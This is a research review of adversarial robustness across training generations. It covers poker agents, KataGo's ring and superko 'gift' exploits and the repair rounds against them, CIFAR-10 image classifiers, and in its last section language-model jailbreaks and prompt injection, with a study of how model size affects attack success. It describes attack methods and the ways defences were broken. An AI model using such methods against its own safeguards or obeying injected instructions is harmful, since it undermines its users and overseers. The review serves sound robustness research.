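In Kuhn poker, the king is the highest of the three cards, so a player who holds it should always call a bet. Kujur's adversary removed that option, which forced the victim to fold a winning hand, and it also made the victim call with the jack, the lowest card. When the adversary could interfere in all six of the victim's situations, the victim lost about one chip a hand and could not have improved with practice, because it had no choices left.

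In Leduc poker the victim usually kept some choice, but it still did not recover:

| Victim's training | Average result per hand |
|---|---|
| No moves removed | +0.05 |
| Moves removed only when tested | −0.58 |
| Training continued with moves removed | −2.65 |
| Trained from scratch with moves removed | −2.71 |

A victim trained from scratch had no earlier training to unlearn, yet it ended with the same results as the experienced one. This suggests that the loss comes mainly from the altered game. The opponent also kept learning and could get better at exploiting the forced moves, which may explain why further training made the victim's results worse. In a longer run on a larger version of Leduc poker, a victim trained by neural fictitious self-play showed no trend toward recovery over 15,000 further episodes.

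Kujur describes this as a failure to adapt, but the figures don't show whether the victim learned poorly or lacked good options. Removing moves lowers the best result that even perfect play can achieve. A fair test of learning would compare the victim with perfect play in the reduced game, which regret minimisation could calculate for games of this size. The runner in You Shall Not Pass, by contrast, had a winning reply available and learned it within one round of retraining. Kujur's result is therefore a poor basis for predicting how long a weakness will last when the victim still has all its moves.

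### What the controls isolate

These experiments are much better controlled than OpenAI's two public trials. The researchers froze each victim and attacked it with a known method. Gleave and colleagues attacked with the same method before and after retraining. Czempin and Gleave varied the number of opponents while keeping the main agent's practice constant, and Ding gave six methods the same number of episodes.

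These comparisons mostly vary the kind of training. To isolate the effect of the amount of training, a researcher would attack the same agent at several stages. Ding did something close to this in the random games, using tables instead of networks so that exploitability could be calculated exactly. Exploitability fell much faster for the methods that solve for an equilibrium at every step than for self-play or fictitious self-play, especially in the larger game. The current level of exploitability would have been a poor predictor of how fast an agent would improve without knowing the training method.

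Researchers have paid less attention to average strength. The best evidence is that the runner that practised against both blockers learned to resist the adversary but became slightly worse against the ordinary blocker.

The agents are also very small. One of the robot networks that Gleave and colleagues examined had two layers of 64 units, while OpenAI Five had more than 150 million parameters. This difference could bias the results in either direction. A larger agent usually trains for far longer, which gives self-play more time to remove easy exploits. But it also tends to play a more complex game and observe more things that an opponent controls, which in Simple Push was enough to make a previously resistant agent exploitable.

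## KataGo's misjudgement of circular groups

KataGo is far larger than the simulated wrestlers and has trained for years, but Wang and colleagues beat it with a similar attack. KataGo's developer, David Wu (lightvector), then tried to fix the weakness, and researchers attacked the repaired program several more times. Networks from every stage of KataGo's training are public, so anyone can replay an attack against versions from different dates.

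Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and an empty point next to a group is one of its liberties. An opponent who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

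In the attack, the adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. The small group inside has few liberties and no way to escape, so KataGo could capture it and save the ring. An amateur would do this almost without thinking, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and losing such a large group decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

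### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary from random weights by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, as if KataGo played without searching. Simulating KataGo's search would have multiplied the computation by the number of positions KataGo examines before each move, known as visits.

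A new adversary that loses every game has little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weak KataGo network and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. After reaching the strongest network, they increased that network's search visits.

Their first adversary exploited passing rather than rings. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the match's scoring rules, which it had also trained on. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected program, so they trained a new one, which learned to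 use rings.

Training the new adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computation on one Nvidia V100 processor). Wang and colleagues estimated this as 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, though a later estimate by an overlapping team was 10%. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo only a little. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

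The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary. These results form a cycle at a level of play where we would expect few cycles under the spinning top hypothesis.

### Other programs and a human attacker

With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against either program by ordinary play. The adversary also still predicted their replies using KataGo's network rather than their own. Its few wins therefore suggest that both programs share KataGo's weakness.

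Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, provided stronger evidence by studying the adversary's games and learning to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He also beat Leela Zero, and other players used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

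Different teams had trained these programs separately, and all the programs had learned the same mistake, so the attack did not depend on an accident in one set of weights. But the programs had much in common, including convolutional networks and AlphaZero-style training, and either could have caused the mistake.

### Why a loop could mislead a network

Wu suspected the convolutional design. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports his proposal that the network had learned a local method of judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups.

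The network could count liberties with a local method that works for most groups but goes wrong on a ring. One convolutional layer mostly works on patches too small to show all the liberties of a large group, but the network could pass partial counts along the group. At each stone, it would take the count from one side, add that stone's own liberties and pass the total to the other side.

In a line of four stones, A to D, whose only liberty is next to A, the count of 1 travels from A to B, C and D. Nothing comes back from D's end, so the total at every stone is 1, which is correct. The method also works for a group with branches, because there is only one path from the liberty to each stone.

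Suppose the stones form a large ring with one liberty left, again next to stone A. The count travels around the ring in both directions, so a stone on the far side receives 1 from each side, for a total of 2. After a full circuit, the count returns to A from both sides, raising its total from 1 to 3. More layers would allow more circuits and raise the total further. A group that the opponent can capture on the next move would therefore appear to have extra liberties.

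Small solid blocks of stones also contain loops, but they appear in every game, so the network would soon learn from self-play to correct for them. Large rings are rare, so a network could play millions of games against itself with a method that fails on them and seldom lose because of it.

This is a simplified model, and KataGo's real computation may be quite different. But there is some evidence that the loop itself causes the error. Tseng and colleagues built a ring position on an 11×11 board that Black was winning, and one of their networks gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they changed a single stone to break the ring, the network's estimate for White fell to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues similarly compared the activity inside KataGo's network with and without the ring. It was much the same up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. Later training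 on ring positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

### A network without the local design

If convolution caused the misjudgement, a network that does not depend on it should evaluate circular groups correctly. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, which can relate any part of the board to any other from its first layer. They trained it by self-play for 563 GPU-days. With 65,536 visits, it reached ninth place on the KGS Go server and won two of three games against professionals.

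The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without having trained against it. After 409 GPU-days of retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand and found it easier to attack than the repaired versions of KataGo.

This rules out convolution as a necessary cause, so Wu's earlier claim about AlphaZero's method and convolutional networks looks too narrow. The result is still consistent with rings being too rare in self-play, because the transformer learned from self-play too. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, suggesting that an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning gives an agent little reason to explore. They can't rule out that deep learning in general is at fault, or that a much deeper transformer would do better. Architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is, since another team's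 hybrid of the two designs, which they cite, was more robust on ring positions but not immune.

The transformer became vulnerable to both adversaries early in training, and this vulnerability showed no sign of decreasing as the network became stronger. The same was true of a small convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison, and losses to the ring attack increased with strength.

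That doesn't prove the weaker early versions were less exploitable. The adversaries had trained against strong networks, and Wang and colleagues found that an attack developed against a late version of KataGo worked poorly on an early one. A new attack aimed at the early versions might have beaten them too. But self-play was not fixing this fault. The transformer's training run used less than 3% of the 21,681 GPU-days that KataGo had used by June 2022, but KataGo's much longer training had not fixed the fault either.

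### Repairs and new attacks, 2022 to 2024

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's training run began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. Online players found other versions of the attack, and Wu added positions from those too, until the share reached a few tenths of a percent.

The original adversary's win rate dropped sharply after several hundred million training steps, or roughly two months at the speed of that run. Playing without search, the June 2022 network had lost all 1,000 games against this adversary. By May 2023, the latest network won 94.2% of 2,050 games without search and all 50 games with 32 visits. The repair therefore took months at most once someone supplied the positions. DeepMind repaired the position AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol about as quickly, but that repair apparently needed only more of the usual training.

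Wang and colleagues ran an adaptive attack by retraining their adversary against the repaired networks, and Tseng and colleagues did the same with later networks. Tseng and colleagues posted their study in June 2024 and revised it before its publication at the AAAI conference in 2025. The figures here come from the revised version, which differs from the first. Each row of the table shows a KataGo network against a ring adversary trained to beat it.

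| KataGo network | Time training on ring positions | Adversary's training, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

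All three repaired networks did better than the June 2022 network, but they show no sign of steady improvement from one to the next. The May 2024 network had received nearly five times as much of this special training as the May 2023 network, yet it lost more often to its own adversary. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more of this training would make KataGo impractical to exploit, but nearly five times as much was not enough.

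The rows don't measure exploitability cleanly, however. The researchers changed the adversary's training settings between attacks, and the 17.5% is only seven wins in 40 games. Retraining took 1,155 GPU-days for the May 2023 network, 1,098 for December 2023 and only 293 for May 2024. Tseng and colleagues attribute the last drop to a slower training schedule in the previous attack and to luck, and do not think the newer network was easier to beat.

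The attacks changed in response to the repairs. Against the December 2023 network, the adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues took this as a sign that fewer versions of the attack still worked. In February 2024, Wu added positions from that attack to KataGo's training. The attack's success rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% to 3%, and it fell faster than after the first repair. The next adversary built a larger, oblong ring.

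Pelrine's attempts give a rough idea of how much human skill the attacks require. He needed more than 20 tries to copy the December 2023 attack, with KataGo at only 512 visits. Against the same network at 4,096 visits, he won with the oblong ring on his third attempt. Another version of the attack was therefore still fairly easy for an expert after the repair had made the first one hard.

KataGo's average strength kept growing after the ring attack in 2022. In 2023 it moved to a new network design that outplayed the older ones with the same amount of computation, and Tseng and colleagues rated the May 2024 network slightly above the December 2023 one. The attack was therefore not a sign that KataGo was near its limit, but continued progress had not removed the weakness by May 2024.

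### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether KataGo had other weaknesses that an adversary already skilled at building rings would never explore. They trained an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to build rings, against the December 2023 network, and it found a different exploit.

The trick uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly sacrifices two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to capture one stone in return, but the rule forbids that move, and a group of the adversary's that was almost certain to be captured survives. The sacrifice would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. KataGo's network had trained under this rule and receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

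This adversary won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, though the network is already superhuman at 64. Its total training was 6% of KataGo's. Its win rate fell steeply beyond about 1,000 visits.

Pelrine's analysis explains why search protects KataGo much better against the gift attack than against ring attacks. The damage from the gift follows within a small, fixed number of moves, so a slightly deeper search finds it. In a ring attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, and the adversary can arrange the position so that the danger lies beyond KataGo's search depth. Pelrine himself could make the gift attack work at one visit but failed at 256 and 512 visits.

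KataGo probably had this weakness before the researchers discovered the attack. After they reported it, Wu checked older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. Similarly, the simulated runner that learned to resist one adversary and then lost to another already had its second weakness before the repair. Wu added gift positions to KataGo's training in February 2024, and the May 2024 network won all 200 games against this adversary. Tseng and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against that network, so the result shows only that the network resists the known attack.

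### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repairs came at intervals and made up a tiny part of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive version on a separate copy of the June 2022 network, in the hope of using up the possible attacks. Each of their nine rounds had two stages:

1. The victim trained until its results stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
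2. The researchers froze the victim and trained the adversary against it, until the adversary won most games at a chosen number of visits or had used up its computing budget.

With at least 16 visits, each victim usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. It kept its old defences, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. In most rounds, however, the next adversary found another way to win.

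In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary did poorly once the victim was allowed 16 visits. But the ninth adversary beat all nine victims, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that the three unsuccessful adversaries had become stuck on poor versions of the attack, and that the victims they faced were no more robust than the last one.

They also trained two separate adversaries that had never met the earlier victims. The table gives the results of all three against the final victim:

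| Adversary | Training, as a share of the victim's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| New, from a version that predates the ring | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| New, from the original ring adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

Both new adversaries won by capturing rings, although one had started without that technique, so rings were still an attractive target after nine rounds of defence. The defence did make the victim harder to beat when it searched more. The original adversary's success against the June 2022 network had quickly extended to high visit counts, but the new adversaries' success did not.

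It is unclear how reassuring their failure at 4,096 visits is. Both had stopped improving when the researchers ended their training, but the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search. The ninth-round adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits proves that the final victim is vulnerable to such attacks.

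### What the defence cost

Over the nine rounds, the victims' training took 282 GPU-days and the adversaries' took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Defending against a known attack takes little compute. The shares in the tables can obscure this because they compare the adversary's compute with that of the victim's entire training, most of which was ordinary self-play. For the final victim, the total also includes the compute used to train the adversaries it practised against.

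A defender who also has to supply the compute for the attacks will therefore get through few rounds. Tseng and colleagues identify this as the bottleneck and suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute. They also suggest policy-space response oracles and similar methods, which might discover circular groups without help.

The defence also made the network somewhat weaker on average. At 4,096 visits, the final victim was rated 107 Elo points below the network it had started from and lost 66% of games to it, though it was still far better than any human. KataGo's developers used a much smaller share of adversarial games in training, so their network lost less strength but was also less well protected.

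The nine rounds complicate the explanation that rings are simply too rare in training. The victims met a ring adversary in 18% of their games and quickly learned to beat it, yet they lost to slightly different rings. In one round the group inside the ring was very large, and in the last round it was a small diamond. A person who can answer one of these attacks can almost certainly answer them all, but the networks had to learn each variation more or less separately. The number of ring games in the training data was therefore a poor guide to how soon the weakness would disappear. The variety of those games may matter more, although none of these experiments varied it while keeping the number fixed.

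Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. None of their defended programs meets this standard. An amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment would capture the group inside the ring and win.

### Weaknesses that repairs removed

Targeted work has fixed other weaknesses of Go programs, most clearly premature passing. Wang and colleagues added a rule against it that applies to every position. The rule hardly affected KataGo's strength, since the protected program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unprotected one at 2,048 visits. It also withstood an adaptive attack, in which the ring adversary trained against the protected program. The researchers checked that none of the adversary's wins came from premature passing.

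Ladders, the long capturing sequences that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn, have a similar remedy. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. Nearly every move in a ladder is forced, so ordinary code can follow the sequence to its end, and the network doesn't have to learn to.

The Flying Dagger is a difficult corner opening. Early versions of KataGo misplayed it, so its developers added positions from the sequence to the training. KataGo now starts about 14% of its self-play games from positions like these, which seldom arise in normal self-play. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without these positions, and the professional Ryan Li beat it with the Flying Dagger. At the researchers' request, he avoided the sequence in the next game, and the transformer won. Two games are very little evidence, but they fit the view that agents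 need to train on supplied positions to learn this opening, because self-play alone is not enough.

These three problems are narrower than the ring. A short piece of code can decide whether a pass is safe or a ladder works. The Flying Dagger always begins with the same few moves in a corner, so a manageable set of positions covers much of it. A ring can be almost any size and lie almost anywhere on the board, and the group inside can take many shapes. Code could easily detect a ring, but detecting it wouldn't show whether it is in danger, which depends on the liberties of several groups and on who can fill them first. Even when an extra input can be added, it may not fix the weakness, as the gift attack shows.

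Of these repairs, only the passing rule had to withstand an adversary trained against it. The evidence for the ladder and Flying Dagger repairs is that a known failure became rare. By that standard, the ring weakness would also have looked repaired in May 2023.

### KataGo since May 2024

The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. That month, the KataGo project began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which the researchers' attack software did not yet support, so their results don't show whether the larger networks misjudge rings as often. The earlier record gives no reason to assume that greater strength alone would have fixed the fault.

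KataGo lost a public match in July 2026, but its opponent started with an advantage. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. The handicap is worth about 18 points, and a computer estimated that it gave him a 99% chance of winning before the first move. The match therefore tested whether he could keep a lead. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he was almost certain to win the first game but lost it through a mistake in one corner. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

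None of the accounts of the match mentions a ring. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game Shin followed a standard opening sequence for more than 50 moves without error. He later split a large KataGo group in the centre and won the fight that followed. In the third game he concentrated on securing territory. He had studied KataGo for months and observed that it takes no desperate risks when it is behind, a habit an opponent might use. But he said he wasn't confident he could beat it consistently with two stones.

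Shin's result is mainly evidence about average strength. It suggests that the best human player, when well prepared, is roughly two stones weaker than KataGo, although three games are too few to give a precise figure. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine stones.

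## Image classifiers and their slow gain in robustness since 2013

An image classifier is a network that names what a picture shows. Like a learned agent, it gets its behaviour from training, and an attacker who chooses its input can make it fail. It isn't an agent itself, because it makes no sequence of moves and normally has no opponent. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this weakness in 2013. A series of results from 2018 onward uses the same test pictures and the same limits on the attacker, which is the longest record on a fixed test for any weakness of neural networks.

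An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier gets it wrong. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker knows the network's weights and can change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. Robust accuracy is the share of the $n$ test pictures that the network $f$ still classifies correctly under the worst change $\delta$ within that limit:

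$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{|\delta|\le 8/255}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right].$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its correct label, and the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum corresponds to the best response in a game, and researchers likewise estimate it by running an attack and counting the pictures the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is.

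Ordinary training provides no protection. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this test, lists an undefended network that classifies 94.78% of the unaltered pictures correctly and 0% of the attacked ones.

### Defences that hid the gradient

The usual attack, projected gradient descent, works as follows:

1. It makes a small random change to the picture.
2. It computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error.
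3. It moves every value a small step in the harmful direction and trims any change that exceeds the limit.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, sometimes thousands of times.

In adversarial training, a short version of this attack alters the training pictures, and the network learns to classify the altered pictures correctly. Many early defences instead made the gradient useless to the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect.

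Some of these defences cleaned the picture before classifying it, with a step that had no usable gradient. Since cleaning barely changes a picture, Athalye and colleagues ran the step normally but computed the gradient as if the step left the picture unchanged. For defences that altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many such alterations. These methods completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. Aleksander Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training did not hide the gradient, and it kept 47% robust accuracy.

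Combining defences didn't solve the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that adaptive attacks defeated several combinations of weak defences with only slight changes to the pictures.

Researchers then began to test their own defences more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen published defences they selected. Many defenders had reused an attack that had worked against an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences.

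A standard attack can't replace testing each defense individually, but it can catch many bad claims with little effort. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with fixed settings, so defenders can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for every entry, restricts the kinds of network it accepts, and lowers an entry's score when someone finds a better attack.

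One of the thirteen broken defences shows why the last rule matters. It kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, which made the gradient erratic. Its robust accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a more persistent attack.

Scores for plain adversarial training have fallen much less under newer attacks. On CIFAR-100, a harder test with 100 classes, one such attack lowered the leading network's score only from 42.67% to 42.66%. The CIFAR-10 series is therefore fairly trustworthy, although each figure is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

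### The CIFAR-10 record

The table lists each year's most robust entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, ranked by its lowest score under any known attack. The last column, from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), gives the best ordinary accuracy any classifier had reached by that year, with or without a defence.

| Year | Robust accuracy of best entry | Ordinary accuracy of same entry | Best ordinary accuracy of any classifier |
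|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | 99.4% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | 99.5% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| 2022 | 65.8% | 91.6% | 99.5% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| 2025–2026 | No entries | – | – |

Robust accuracy rose by 29.7 points in six years, or 4.9 points a year. Nearly three quarters of that gain had come by 2020, and the rate since then has been about 2 points a year. The ordinary accuracy of the same entries rose by 1.1 points a year.

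If the best ordinary accuracy of any classifier was 96.0% in 2018, it has risen by about 0.6 points a year, almost all of it before 2021. A network published in 2016 had already reached 96.0%. The rise appears to be about 1 point a year only when measured from a lower 2018 figure, which comes from an incomplete list.

Robust accuracy gained more points mainly because it had more room to rise. But the error rate under attack only halved in six years, from 56% to 26%, while the best ordinary error rate fell eightfold in four years, from 4% in 2016 to 0.5% in 2020. Average performance thus came close to its limit while the weakness remained serious. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance".

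Much of the gain in robustness came from more training data. In 2020, one team found that training the same network design with extra images raised its robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. Later entries used images made by image generators. The best network of 2023 used 50 million of them, and the best of 2024 used 300 million. Adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training, so adding data requires a lot more computation.

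### A ceiling near 90%

The best entry of 2024 came from a study of how far this approach could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial pictures. They also varied the quality of the pictures. They then fitted formulas to the networks' loss, a measure of error on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures. For pictures of perfect quality, their main formula is

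$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the results. The two fractions shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E$ remains however large they become. Worse pictures increase both $E$ and $B$.

When Bartoldson and colleagues converted the loss into accuracy, the curve levelled off near 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for their best network. That is roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

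The formula worked well within the tested range, predicting the loss on two sets of artificial pictures that had not been used to fit it. The fitted formulas also indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about 1 point. These successes are much weaker evidence for a prediction about training runs hundreds of millions of times larger.

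Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on the same attacked pictures to check whether the predicted ceiling was below 100% because of a fault in the formula. Three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network had got wrong, and they got about 64% right on average. Assuming people would also get right every picture the network did, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

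Some of the attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. The attack could make a horse look like a different animal, for example, or leave no clear object at all. The researchers judged 727 pictures invalid for this reason. Without them, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human score from 90.5% to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so the invalid pictures explain why nobody can score 100% but not why the network does worse than people.

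The match between the human score and the ceiling may be partly a coincidence. Only three people took part, all from the research team, and the attack targeted a single network. Attacking a more robust network would have produced different pictures, on which people might have done better or worse.

### What has happened to the forecast

Nobody has beaten the 2024 record on the leaderboard. Bunzel notes that the leaderboard's newest model was still from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as number one. In June 2024 another team added a component to that network and appeared to raise its robust accuracy to 75.3%. A stronger attack reduced the figure to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's accuracy.

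This fits a forecast of slow growth, but it doesn't test the ceiling. The leaderboard depends on researchers submitting their networks, so a lack of entries could mean less interest rather than less progress. Work on defences has continued, and *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) claims to roughly match the best methods that use no extra data. The forecast also assumes that methods stay much the same. In limit poker, a change of method cut exploitability to a fiftieth of what the earlier trend predicted.

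A later study suggests that robustness also improves slowly against changes more visible than tiny pixel edits. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 classifiers on pictures altered in ways such as having coloured shapes drawn over them. The attack success rate was about 3 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and about 13 points lower for each tenfold increase in network size. These effects overlap because the larger networks also tended to have more training data. None of the changes targeted a particular network, so the study tested performance on unusual pictures more than worst-case performance.

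Zimmerli and colleagues also trained some networks on pictures covered with these shapes. The networks then handled other arrangements of shapes but not new colours. KataGo's training on ring positions had a similar limit.

### Robust and ordinary accuracy

Defended networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures than undefended ones. Bunzel compared 184 defended networks with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 in the test described here and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. On CIFAR-100 the average drop was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact matches of design.

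Robustness can trade off against ordinary accuracy. Suppose a faint texture identifies the object in 95% of pictures, its outline does so in 90%, and an attacker can alter only the texture. A network that relies on texture gets 95% of ordinary pictures right but none of the attacked ones, while a network that relies on outlines gets 90% of both. Training for ordinary accuracy therefore favours texture, and adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by five percentage points if it shifts the network to outlines.

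Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis for the view that it is, and other work for the view that better training can reconcile the two goals. On the leaderboard, both kinds of accuracy rose together between 2018 and 2024, so better methods have at least made the trade-off less severe.

Go has no such trade-off in principle, because a player who always found a perfect move would also be impossible to exploit. KataGo lost 107 Elo points after nine rounds of adversarial training, but that loss must have come from the training or the limits of the network, since the rules of Go don't require it. Game-playing agents may therefore become robust faster than classifiers have, because they don't have to give up useful information to do so.

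### An artificial test and limited demand

More than ten years after Szegedy and colleagues described the weakness, the best CIFAR-10 network still failed on a quarter of the attacked pictures. Researchers had already written over 2,000 papers on the subject by about 2020, according to the RobustBench website. Evidently, a weakness can be widely known, precisely testable and heavily studied without being repaired quickly.

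But the test is artificial, because a real attacker often doesn't know a network's weights and has no reason to keep every pixel within 3% of its original value. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that robustness to these small changes is necessary but not sufficient for security, and that achieving it is still a largely unsolved problem. A company could fix this weakness, making its network considerably less accurate on ordinary images, and still be open to simpler attacks.

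Companies therefore had little reason to pay for a fix. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but lacked tools to handle them, and they described the threat as "futuristic". Stronger commercial demand might have brought faster progress. Since then, according to Rando and colleagues, researchers have turned to language models, where both attacks and progress are harder to measure.

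## Language models and their resistance to attack across generations

A language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers release new models every few months, but the tests change almost as often, which makes it harder to check whether the attacks that beat one generation still work on the next.

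A jailbreak gets a model to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that diverts the agent from its user's request.

### What size does on its own

A new generation may bring a larger model, more training and new safeguards at once. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of size by attacking many models from two families. The ten Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and share a design and training text, so they differ in little except size. The Qwen2.5 models tested are newer and much more capable, and range from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

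Most of the tasks required a simple judgement, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive, so that it would be clear whether an attack had worked. The success rate counts only the examples that a model got right before the attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes don't make it look easier to attack.

Larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, one strong attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Accuracy on unaltered examples was a poor guide to these weaknesses. The smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of the unaltered spam examples correctly, and the largest at least 99%.

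Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed to resist attacks better on two of the four classification tasks. Larger models were also consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. But the versions tested on refusal had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the trend arose because larger models learn more from each safety training example.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports similar unevenness for three sizes of Qwen2.5, where the benefit of a larger model depended on the kind of attack. It also reports that models became less safe after some later stages of training, including one that teaches a model which answers people prefer and one that rewards it for solving problems with checkable answers. Developers use both stages to make models more useful, so a model can gain average strength and lose robustness in the same stage.

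### How much adversarial training helps

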